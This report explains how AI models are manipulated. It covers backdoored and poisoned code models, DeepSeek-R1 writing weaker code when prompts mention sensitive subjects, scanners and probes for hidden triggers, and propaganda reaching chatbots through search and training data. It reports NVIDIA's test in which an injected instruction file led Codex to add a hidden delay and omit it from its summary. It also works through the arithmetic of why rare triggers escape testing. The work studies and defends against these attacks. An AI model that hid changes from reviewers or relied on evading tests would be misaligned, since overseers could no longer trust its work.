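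Someone who only supplies data to a developer has less control than Paxton-Fear or Mada had, though they may not need to supply much. Mada cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned examples out of 450,000 were enough to put a backdoor in a code model. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds no public evidence that anyone outside a laboratory has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

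### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive subjects

One widely used open model writes less secure code in response to certain words. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model from the earlier jailbreak case. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model directly so that filters in DeepSeek's app couldn't affect the results.

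The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the system prompt, most of which described who the code was for. They ran every combination five times, which gave 30,250 answers. The descriptions were irrelevant to the tasks, so they shouldn't have affected the security of the code.

R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt had no such description. That is a relative increase of 43%. Mentions of Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, also made the code significantly less secure.

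I̶t would be a mistake to lean too heavily on the 27.2%.

Each version of the system prompt produced only 250 answers, so the Tibet figure means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. With 121 versions, a few would have high rates by chance. An AI model graded the answers, and it was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code in a sample of 85 that a person had checked. The overall pattern is more convincing than this one figure, because the effect was especially strong for subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

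CrowdStrike also asked R1 for a complete web app in a prompt that combined several of these subjects, including Uyghurs. Every version had severe flaws. In one, anyone could open the administrators' page and see the users' data. When the researchers asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much milder.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't deliberately train R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to respond negatively to certain subjects. R1 may then have learned to associate words related to those subjects with bad behavior in general, including bad code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow makes a model behave badly in unrelated ways. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to confirm the cause.

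R1's refusals support the innocent explanation. It refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its reasoning. A saboteur would want Falun Gong to install the flawed program, but a refusal sends them to another assistant. Some of the flaws would also have been useless to a saboteur. In one example, the code wasn't valid in the programming language R1 was using, so it would probably have failed the first time anyone ran it.

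The small size of the effect is weaker evidence against sabotage, since a cautious attacker might settle for a small increase. But DeepSeek had a legal reason to do censorship training, which could explain both the refusals and the bad code, while a sabotage plan would explain only the bad code.

The bias also seems to have spread to another model. CrowdStrike tested a smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek had made by training an existing Llama model on R1's answers. The smaller model had much the same biases, and they were often more extreme. Developers who train a model on another model's answers may therefore introduce such flaws without anyone intending it.

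### Packages, insiders and tampered dependencies

An attacker who wants to get into one company's software usually has easier options than poisoning its coding assistant. A malicious package, for instance, runs inside the company's program without involving a model. Miasma spread partly this way, as did the Shai-Hulud worm, which NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes as its ancestor.

A person can also write the flaw. A reader commenting on Schneier's *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* draws a comparison with XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool to which a trusted contributor added a backdoor in February 2024. That contributor didn't need access to any company that used the tool. An employee of the target company could add a backdoor to the company's own code, and would have a much better idea of which flaws would be useful.

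An attacker can make a coding agent act against its user without changing the model. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which the company's security team added a malicious package it had built to a small project. When OpenAI's coding agent Codex worked on the project, the package created an instruction file that the agent treated as coming from the project's owner. The user had asked for a trivial change to a greeting, but Codex added a five-minute delay to the program and left it out of the summary a reviewer would read.

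NVIDIA reported this attack to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI decided that it added little to the risk from a malicious package, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the attacker's code is already running by the time the agent reads the instructions. The attack still matters here because it is the closest substitute for a poisoned coding model.

The delay was harmless, but the same method could presumably add a security flaw to the company's own code, where it would stay after someone removed the package. But the attack works only on projects that install the package. A poisoned model could put flaws even into the code of a company that checks every package it uses.

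So a malicious package is a good substitute for training-data poisoning when the attacker has a particular target, provided that the target will install it. It can also work for an attacker who wants to reach thousands of companies, since that many may use the same package. The two attacks differ mostly in how defenders can repair the damage. Once defenders find a malicious package, they can identify everyone who installed it and replace it with a clean version. A poisoned model would write a different program for each user, and retraining the model wouldn't fix programs it had already written.

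Banerjee illustrates this with an imagined attack in 2028. Chinese intelligence poisons a popular coding agent, and the developer discovers it nine months later. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the flawed code, so companies have to rewrite nearly everything the agent produced. The scenario probably exaggerates the difficulty, because companies could search the code for the type of flaw that revealed the attack. The attackers would also have to search, since they wouldn't know in advance which programs had the flaw.

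Semgrep compares a tampered model to a compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor to the programs it produced, and to new versions of itself. Reading the compiler's source code wouldn't have revealed the backdoor. The comparison fits the model's weights better than its output. Reading the weights wouldn't reveal the tampering either, but a coding assistant writes ordinary source code that a reviewer or a scanning program can check, while people seldom read what a compiler produces.

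An employee of the AI developer could instead swap the weights or edit the system prompt to request flawed code, though any colleague could read that instruction. The attacker who most needs poisoning is therefore an outsider who wants flaws scattered across many companies' code, with no single package that defenders can remove. The experiments above all gave the attacker more access than such an outsider would have. The study of hidden commands gave the attacker only an outsider's access, but its natural trigger worked only with about half a million poisoned documents.

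### How many prompts should set it off?

Banerjee doubts that an attack like the one in his story would succeed. The backdoor in the story responds to signs that code is American, so it would appear constantly, and he thinks someone would probably find it before release. An obscure trigger would be easier to hide but would affect only the few projects that contain it.

It is possible to put numbers on this from the tester's side. Suppose that the trigger occurs in a share p of all prompts. A random test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one test meets the trigger is therefore

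1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives the result for 1,000 tests. The last column shows how often the trigger would occur if people then sent the model a billion prompts.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Chance that 1,000 random tests include it | Occurrences in a billion prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.996% | 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The first and last rows support Banerjee's objection. But a popular model has far more users than testers, so even a trigger that the tests will almost certainly miss can occur a thousand times in use. A developer would need about three million random tests to have a 95% chance of hitting a one-in-a-million trigger.

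A tester who happens to use the trigger may still not notice the backdoor. Sudden nonsense from a chatbot is clearly a problem, but security flaws are common in generated code. R1, for example, wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no sensitive subject in the prompt. If a trigger appears in 1 of 100 prompts and a tester would recognize the problem in only one of every ten triggered answers, the tester would recognize it in an average of 1 of 1,000 prompts. The chance of discovery in 1,000 tests would then be 63%, compared with almost 100% if the tester recognized the problem every time.

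Even that assumes one answer can reveal the backdoor. To distinguish a 27.2% rate of flawed code from a 19% rate with reasonable confidence, a tester would need roughly 400 answers with the trigger and 400 without it. The tester would also have to know which answers belong in each group.

This makes broad backdoors harder to find than Banerjee's objection suggests, at least when the harm is a modest increase in ordinary mistakes. But testers don't have to choose prompts at random. CrowdStrike found R1's bias by trying subjects that the Chinese government was likely to consider sensitive. With this good guess, it didn't need millions of tests, although its report came out ten months after the model's release.

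Guessing the trigger also helps when it is a date. A date trigger like the one in *Sleeper Agents* might never occur in tests before release, then occur a year later in nearly every prompt that states the date. The formula doesn't help when p changes like this, but a developer can run the same coding tasks with different dates in the prompt and compare the answers. Other natural triggers are harder to guess. For example, *Poison with Style* describes code models that respond to a developer's own programming style.

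The share of prompts is also a poor measure of the number of victims. Few people ask a model to edit the Linux kernel, so a tester could easily miss Mada's trigger, but a flaw that got into the kernel could affect a huge number of computers. However, the kernel's developers review proposed changes, and Mada didn't test whether they would accept a flawed one.

Banerjee suggests that a narrow backdoor with a trigger the attacker has to place in the code might be useful against organizations the attacker has already broken into. This seems like a weak reason to poison a model, because someone who can already change an organization's code can add the flaw directly. The backdoor would save them only the risk of making further changes themselves.

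### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Ordinary tests can easily miss a narrow trigger, so researchers have tried to find backdoors by examining the model itself. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner for open-weight models that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect.

Microsoft found that backdoored models are especially likely to repeat the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner therefore gets the model to produce memorized text, picks out suspicious pieces, and tries each one in ordinary prompts. It then looks for signs that Microsoft found in backdoored models, such as the model concentrating on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, or its answer becoming much more predictable because the trigger calls for a particular response. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, since part of it is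 often enough to set off the backdoor.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed response to the trigger and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did somewhat worse on six models trained to write insecure code, recovering a working trigger in most but not all of them. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner has more difficulty when the output varies, as flawed code does.

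Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. If someone used such a scanner on a large public collection in which almost every model is clean, most of the alarms could be false.

The scanner may also struggle with triggers that aren't fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption, though not Microsoft's full scanner, on a model with a backdoor for obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it wouldn't have triggered it. Planted flaws are most worrying when the trigger is a subject, a project or a date, and a search for memorized strings seems least suited to finding those triggers.

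Another approach is to monitor the model's internal activity during use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work on sleeper agents in which simple detectors, called linear probes, could tell when the model was about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% on a measure of how reliably a detector ranks a bad case above a normal one, and some worked without any information about the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switched languages after a known trigger, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. However, many of these features only detected the trigger, and turning them off rarely stopped the models from switching languages.

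Monitoring of this kind would largely avoid the problem in the table, because the monitor checks every prompt instead of a sample of 1,000. But it has to be extremely accurate. If the trigger occurs once in a million prompts and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for each prompt that contains the trigger. The developer would need a second check, such as scanning the code generated from flagged prompts for flaws.

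Nearly all of these detection results come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, and some researchers doubt that real ones would look similar. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, describes test models in which both the trigger and the response were random sentences of 5 to 20 words, a behavior that would be of little use to a real attacker.

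Hughes, Xing and colleagues make this criticism after training a few hundred backdoored models. They used inexpensive fine-tuning, as most such studies do, and found that it often changed the models in other ways. For example, the backdoored models were much easier to jailbreak, and their scores on a truthfulness test moved by as much as 10 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues argue that a developer would notice such changes and never release the model. If so, such studies may overstate how easily an attacker could plant an unnoticed backdoor. The same doubt applies to Mada's experiment, since he checked the models' code repairs but not their general behavior.

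Finding the trigger was still difficult. Two methods that search for prompts producing the bad behavior never recovered the planted trigger, because they found ordinary jailbreaks instead. The best method recovered it 42% of the time, even though the researchers had specified the behavior to look for.

Hughes and colleagues think a defender has to know something about the attacker's purpose, because every model contains many harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when asked to, and a search for any unusual response would turn up too many of them. Microsoft takes the opposite view, that a practical scanner can't assume anything about the attacker's purpose. This disagreement matters less for planted security flaws, because a defender can guess that the attacker wants insecure code. Searching for that code is the harder problem, because it has no fixed form and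 models write plenty of it without a backdoor.

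## Russian propaganda reaching chatbots through web search

A government can get chatbots to repeat its version of the news by publishing web pages for them to find through search, without getting anything into their training data. Most of the evidence about the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, concerns search, though people often describe the network as an attempt to poison AI models.

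### The Pravda network

The French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 sites in the Pravda (Russian for "truth") network in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper by the developers of a multilingual language model. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) describes the sites as aggregators that translate material from other pro-Kremlin sources in bulk.

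NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, estimates that the network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Pulse Z cites a lower count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or about 2.2 million for the year. By ISD's count, the network was publishing as many as 23,000 a day in May 2025.

Few people seem to read the Pravda network's sites. The German broadcaster DW reports that some Pravda pages get around 1,000 visitors a month, while the website of the Russian state news channel RT gets more than 14.4 million visits. In February 2025 a US nonprofit, the American Sunlight Project, warned that the network was probably designed to manipulate AI models rather than to attract readers. It called this "LLM grooming".

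NewsGuard came to the same conclusion a month later. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 48% of the answers debunked the claims and 18% were inconclusive. Sadeghi and Blachez also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, as telling a conference of Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

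It is reasonable to think the Pravda network is aimed at chatbots, but the evidence is circumstantial. The network may have few readers because it is bad at attracting them, or because its sponsors pay by the article, regardless of readership. Dougan's remark shows that someone had pitched the idea to Russian officials, but not that the network was built around it. The 33% figure doesn't show how the claims got into the chatbots' answers.

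### Telling search apart from training

A Pravda page can change a chatbot's answer in two ways. The page can enter the training data, so that the model learns its claim and can repeat it without an internet connection. Or the chatbot can find the page when it searches the web to answer a user. Miller (2026) points out in *AI Manipulation* that the second method, retrieval poisoning, works "without touching the model at all".

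NewsGuard's summary doesn't clearly distinguish web search from training. Its reference to the chatbots' "retrieved data" suggests search, but it also mentions flooding "web crawlers", which could mean either.

One test is to ask the same question many times with search on and with search off. If the false claim appears only with search on, it came from search. If it also appears with search off, the model may have learned it in training, or it may just be agreeing with a claim in the question, as when someone asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery. To control for this, a tester could also ask about similar made-up claims that nobody has published. If the model agreed with the published claims more often than the made-up ones with search off, training would be the likely reason.

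Even that wouldn't show that Pravda was responsible, because the network copies other outlets and the model could have learned the same claim from RT. To rule that out, the tester would need claims that appeared only on Pravda sites.

Checking dates is easier, because a model can't have learned about an event that happened after its training data ends. The same reasoning showed that DuckDuckGo's answer about Trump and rabies came from a web page. NewsGuard's first audit used claims going back to April 2022, which the models could have picked up from training data or from web search. Later audits mostly used recent claims and chatbots with web access, so they measure the influence of search results.

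Some Pravda text probably is in training data. The developers of TildeOpen filtered the network's domains out of theirs, and say they know of no earlier model whose developers had done this kind of filtering. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* also found Wikipedia contributors using Pravda pages as sources, and developers train on Wikipedia. But the audits don't isolate any effect of this on a finished model. (The next section covers better evidence about state media in training data.)

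### How the choice of questions changes the result

Alyukov and colleagues ran a small audit in April 2025 to check NewsGuard's result. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions in Manchester and Bern, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

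They took five of the questions from NewsGuard's report. Another five repeated very specific claims from Pravda stories, for example that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The other three were about well-known claims that reputable media had already debunked. The table gives the share of answers with a Pravda link for different selections from the same data, calculated from their counts.

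| Questions | Chatbots | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | All four | 416 | 34 (8%) |
| Three well-known claims | All four | 96 | 0 (0%) |
| The other ten | All four | 320 | 34 (11%) |
| The other ten | Copilot only | 80 | 28 (35%) |

A tester could therefore have reported anything from 0% to 35% without getting a single fact wrong.

The wording of the prompts matters too. Alyukov and colleagues asked neutral questions and requested a "yes" or "no", which makes it easy for a chatbot to deny the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, of not publishing its full set of prompts, and of counting answers that flagged a claim as false as if they had repeated it. The last accusation is hard to assess because NewsGuard's breakdown has a separate category for debunked claims.

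An audit's questions also become less useful over time, because the publicity around a well-known audit partly corrects the answers it found wrong. When someone informally retried NewsGuard's prompts in November 2025, for an article that the University of Technology Sydney published, no Pravda sources turned up, and ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed two of the false claims with links to fact-checkers (UTS (2025)). By then journalists had been writing about those claims for months.

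In July 2026 NewsGuard worked with the US broadcaster NPR on a new test, using 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran that had first appeared since December 2025. They asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each claim, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. The other responses included muddled answers as well as complete failures.

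NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which most of the other audits didn't do. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk the claims most of the time. So someone who switches from a search engine to a chatbot may see less propaganda, while someone who reads only the AI summary may see more.

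### Higher rates from other audits

The British think tank Demos reported in July 2026 on a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021 as a fake human rights organization, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. Miller, Perry and Devine, in *GEO for Geopolitics*, took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and asked five models about them in English, German and French.

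Of the 3,000 answers, 16.6% endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims. One of OpenAI's models cited the foundation as evidence for the claim that Ukraine was sending processed human meat to its front-line warehouses.

OpenAI replied that this model, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT, according to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026). Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model that Demos tested from its finished product. These are good reasons not to read 16.6% as the rate for ordinary users, though many companies build their own products on cheap models like these.

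The report also argues that the foundation set up its sites so that AI systems would pick them up, partly because 98% of the pages it examined put no limit on how much text AI crawlers could take. This is weak evidence, since a site with no rules about crawlers also lets them all in. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a scathing blog post, accepts that chatbots answer leading questions about invented stories as if the stories were true roughly one time in six, but says this doesn't show that Russia designed the sites to target AI.

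The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI). GDI chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of another 128.

However, GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if it included a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. That comes to about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's. These figures are much closer to the other audits' results than the headline figure is.

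One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defense and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral was asked eight times, and its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact, so an audit that used a single query could have recorded either result.

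These figures don't measure how often ordinary answers contain propaganda. If one question in a thousand were about a subject like Volnoye, a 70% rate on those questions would amount to 0.07% of all answers. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots, which would let researchers measure how common such questions are.

### Gaps in coverage

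Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A search on such a subject returns whatever exists, and the chatbot uses it. The researchers argue that if Pravda had successfully groomed the models, links to it would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions, not just obscure ones.

This argument works better for search than for training. A link shows that the chatbot found a page while answering, but a model that had learned a claim in training could repeat it without linking to anything. Fourteen of the study's 21 false answers came from Gemini, which never linked to a Pravda site. It might have used other websites, learned the claims in training, or guessed wrong. The researchers didn't test these possibilities against each other, and say they can't fully rule out that the chatbots made things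 up.

Gaps and manipulation can also overlap, because a propagandist can fill a gap on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does this, since it translates stories whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many gaps without trying to, and its sponsors get the same benefit.

The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), studied the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research center in Riga. It analyzed 18,263 answers from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search product and Google's AI Overviews. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

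Only 1% of those hostile citations were to the Pravda network, and most were to open Russian state media and institutions. The citations were also most common on well-documented subjects, the opposite of what we would expect if a shortage of coverage caused them.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. The Latvian study counted citations, and the answers were generally factual. Russian state outlets publish so much in Russian on major subjects, such as elections, that a search in Russian finds them even when there are plenty of other sources, so gaps in coverage don't explain those citations. The studies that attribute the problem to gaps looked at false claims, such as an invented story about a village, which a chatbot is more likely to repeat when nobody has written a correction.

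Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants select sources, not to a coordinated campaign. Exposure didn't rise before the election, and Russian-language answers about the Swedish election that year had a similar problem, at a rate of 20.9%. Riddle reports that in an earlier ISD audit, almost a fifth of answers cited Russian state-attributed sources, and the language of the question made little difference. But ISD tested only English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, so it couldn't have found the gap between Russian and the other languages.

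This makes Pravda look less important than its reputation suggests. For a Russian-speaking voter in Latvia, the main source of state propaganda in these answers was Russian state media publishing under its own name, although the assistants rarely identified it as state media.

### The Social Design Agency documents

The best evidence that Russian operators want to influence chatbots comes from a different organization, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions for spreading disinformation on the Kremlin's behalf. Reporters from Delfi Estonia obtained internal files from the company and shared them with other media, according to VSquare. Baker and Bengani (2026) reviewed 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026 for the Bloomberg article *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*.

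The files describe a plan called Project 2026 for a network of media outlets, fake think tanks and reference sites that resemble Wikipedia. A planning document from January 2026 says the agency's German project had created 200,000 web pages. It sets monthly targets of editing 100 articles for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. A proposal for Armenia, dated two months before the country's June election, describes a copy of Wikipedia with pro-Russian material in its most popular pages, including invented crimes attributed to a leading politician.

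The files are probably genuine. Most have no company logo, but they resemble earlier leaks from the agency, and Bloomberg used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites in the screenshots had existed. Almost all of the sites were hosted at one Russian server address, which also appears in the documents.

It is less clear what the agency meant by "train". The agency can't train ChatGPT, and outsiders don't decide when OpenAI collects data for a new model. A monthly target makes more sense if "train" means getting pages into chatbots' search results and checking the answers, but the agency may have used the word just to impress a client.

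The documents show what the agency intended but very little about what it achieved. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and the agency's files are full of performance targets. Bloomberg found three sites that fit the Armenian plan. Their hosting provider suspended them on June 9, two days after the election. The prime minister, whom Russian operations had been smearing, won decisively. Bloomberg's report does not measure whether any chatbot's answers changed, and it does not connect the agency to the Pravda network.

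### What planted pages can and can't replace

A propagandist who wants chatbots to repeat a news story does better to plant web pages than to poison training data. Planted pages can work as soon as a search engine finds them, which may take only days. DuckDuckGo was repeating the rabies hoax less than three weeks after Trump's supposed death. A story planted in training data can't reach users until a new model is released, and by then the news is old. With planted pages, the propagandist can also check the chatbot's answers and publish something else if the first attempt fails.

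Planted pages have no effect when a chatbot answers without searching, as it may when a user asks for an essay on the history of Ukraine. An outsider would still have to poison the training data to influence those answers. When a chatbot does search, planted pages compete with everything else it finds, and one good fact-check can be enough to counter them. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots had found him corrections that existed only in Turkish.

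The effect also depends on the pages staying available. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. A developer can add such a list in an afternoon, but removing something a model has learned may require retraining the model.

Blocking a site doesn't necessarily stop the claim, though. In GDI's test, 10 of 34 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. Other sites may have carried the same stories. Pravda's copying can also bring back material from outlets that the EU has blocked.

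The EU banned RT and Sputnik soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but more than four years later most chatbots still gave users access to content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). As long as developers leave these outlets in their search results, Russia has little need to poison training data to get its version of the news into chatbots' answers.

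## Political slant and false facts learned in training

A government that controls its country's press may be able to influence chatbots even when they don't search the web, because in some languages the state has written or approved much of the online political text that developers train on. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether this text changes how models describe governments. Their work concerns training, whereas the audits of the Pravda network mostly measured the influence of search results. They ran five studies on China and one comparing 37 countries.

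### Chinese state media in training data

Waight and colleagues started with text that the Chinese state had clearly shaped: 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas. They looked for long stretches of the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the subject.

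The researchers note that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison is uneven because they counted copies of state text anywhere on the web but counted Wikipedia pages only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in a similar way, state text still had 12 times as many matches.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked all of those sites would still collect most of this text.

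Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues next looked for signs that commercial models had memorized state text. They chose 1,000 phrases typical of this text, each 20 words long, and gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of each phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. This is good evidence that the models had trained on state text, but it doesn't show that the text affected their answers to other questions.

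### Adding state text to an open model

The third study is the only one of the six that tests cause and effect directly. Waight and colleagues took a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One copy trained on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media with similar subjects and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. All the copies then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a model that had received only the post-training.

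After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favorable answer to Chinese prompts almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text also made the answers more favorable, but less so. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web text answered that it is. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

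The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in languages that share some of its characters, such as Japanese. It also reached English.

This experiment shows that scripted news can slant a model, and slants it more than other news about the same events. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a commercial model. The Chinese documents came last in pretraining, when new text tends to have the most influence, whereas developers normally mix such text with the rest of the training data. The 80% figure also measures only how often an answer was more favorable, not how much more favorable it was.

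### Audits of commercial models

If state text has a similar effect on commercial models, they should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to models in both languages, then translated the answers so that judges couldn't tell which language each was written in. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to 70 prompts about China and picked the one originally written in Chinese as more favorable 75.3% of the time. For 191 prompts about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

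When an AI model judged the answers, the gap was wider in larger models. The Chinese answer was more favorable in 84.0% of comparisons for GPT-4o versus 72.6% for GPT-3.5, and in 88.2% for Claude Opus versus 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. The fifth study found the same pattern in questions that real people had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, 822 from ChatGPT logs and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

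These audits show only a correlation, since the researchers couldn't change the commercial models' training data. The prompts about other subjects rule out a general tendency to write more favorably in Chinese. But Chinese speakers might write more warmly about their own country even with a free press, and the models could have learned that from their writing.

The sixth study helps answer this objection. It covers 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, with about 134 prompts per country. The less press freedom a country had, the more its national language produced answers favorable to its government, compared with English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages differed little, and those in the national language were sometimes slightly more critical. If national pride were the whole explanation, these countries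 should show the same favorable gap.

This is still a correlation across 37 countries, which differ in many ways besides press freedom. For example, some of their languages have much more text on the web than others. The models in the *Nature* paper are now obsolete, so the researchers repeated the audit on newer ones. Their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports the same relationship for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

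Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best fits all six. They seem right, because the Llama experiment provides a cause, the memorized phrases show that the text reached commercial models, and the audits find the slant in the languages where the theory predicts it. It is still unknown how much of the slant in a particular commercial model comes from state media.

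### Propaganda written for people

The Chinese government scripted its articles for newspaper readers, and the researchers say in the *Good Authority* article that they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence language models. Their paper calls the mechanism similar to poisoning but says it doesn't require intent. This isn't poisoning by the usual definition, which requires intent, but it is useful evidence about what a government could do on purpose.

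Such a government would have little trouble getting its text into training data. He and colleagues objected that most poisoning experiments assume this access, but here the text reached commercial models without anyone trying to put it there, and its apparent effects survived the developers' filtering and post-training. State outlets also tend to leave their articles free to read, while independent newspapers put theirs behind paywalls or sue AI companies for using them. Independent publishers that block crawlers may therefore increase the state's share of the remaining training data.

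A government can also use censorship to reduce the amount of text that contradicts its claims, which an outsider who can only publish web pages can't do. A political claim normally has plenty of text against it, whereas almost nothing in the clean data contradicted the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

A government has this advantage mostly in its own language. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of consistently worded text in a language that has little training data and is spoken mainly in one country. By contrast, a government that wanted to change what Americans read in English would be adding to a huge body of text that it can't censor.

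NewsGuard estimates that the Pravda network published more articles in 2024 alone than the 3.1 million documents in CulturaX that matched Chinese state text. But the network's articles are spread over many languages, and a developer can remove most of them by blocking a couple of hundred sites. By contrast, blocking official sites would have removed at most about an eighth of the matching Chinese documents.

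A deliberate campaign would therefore add the least slant where it is easiest to run, because the state's ordinary press already slants the training data. Its main benefit would be reaching people who use foreign chatbots in that language, including those living abroad, whose news the government doesn't control.

### False medical facts

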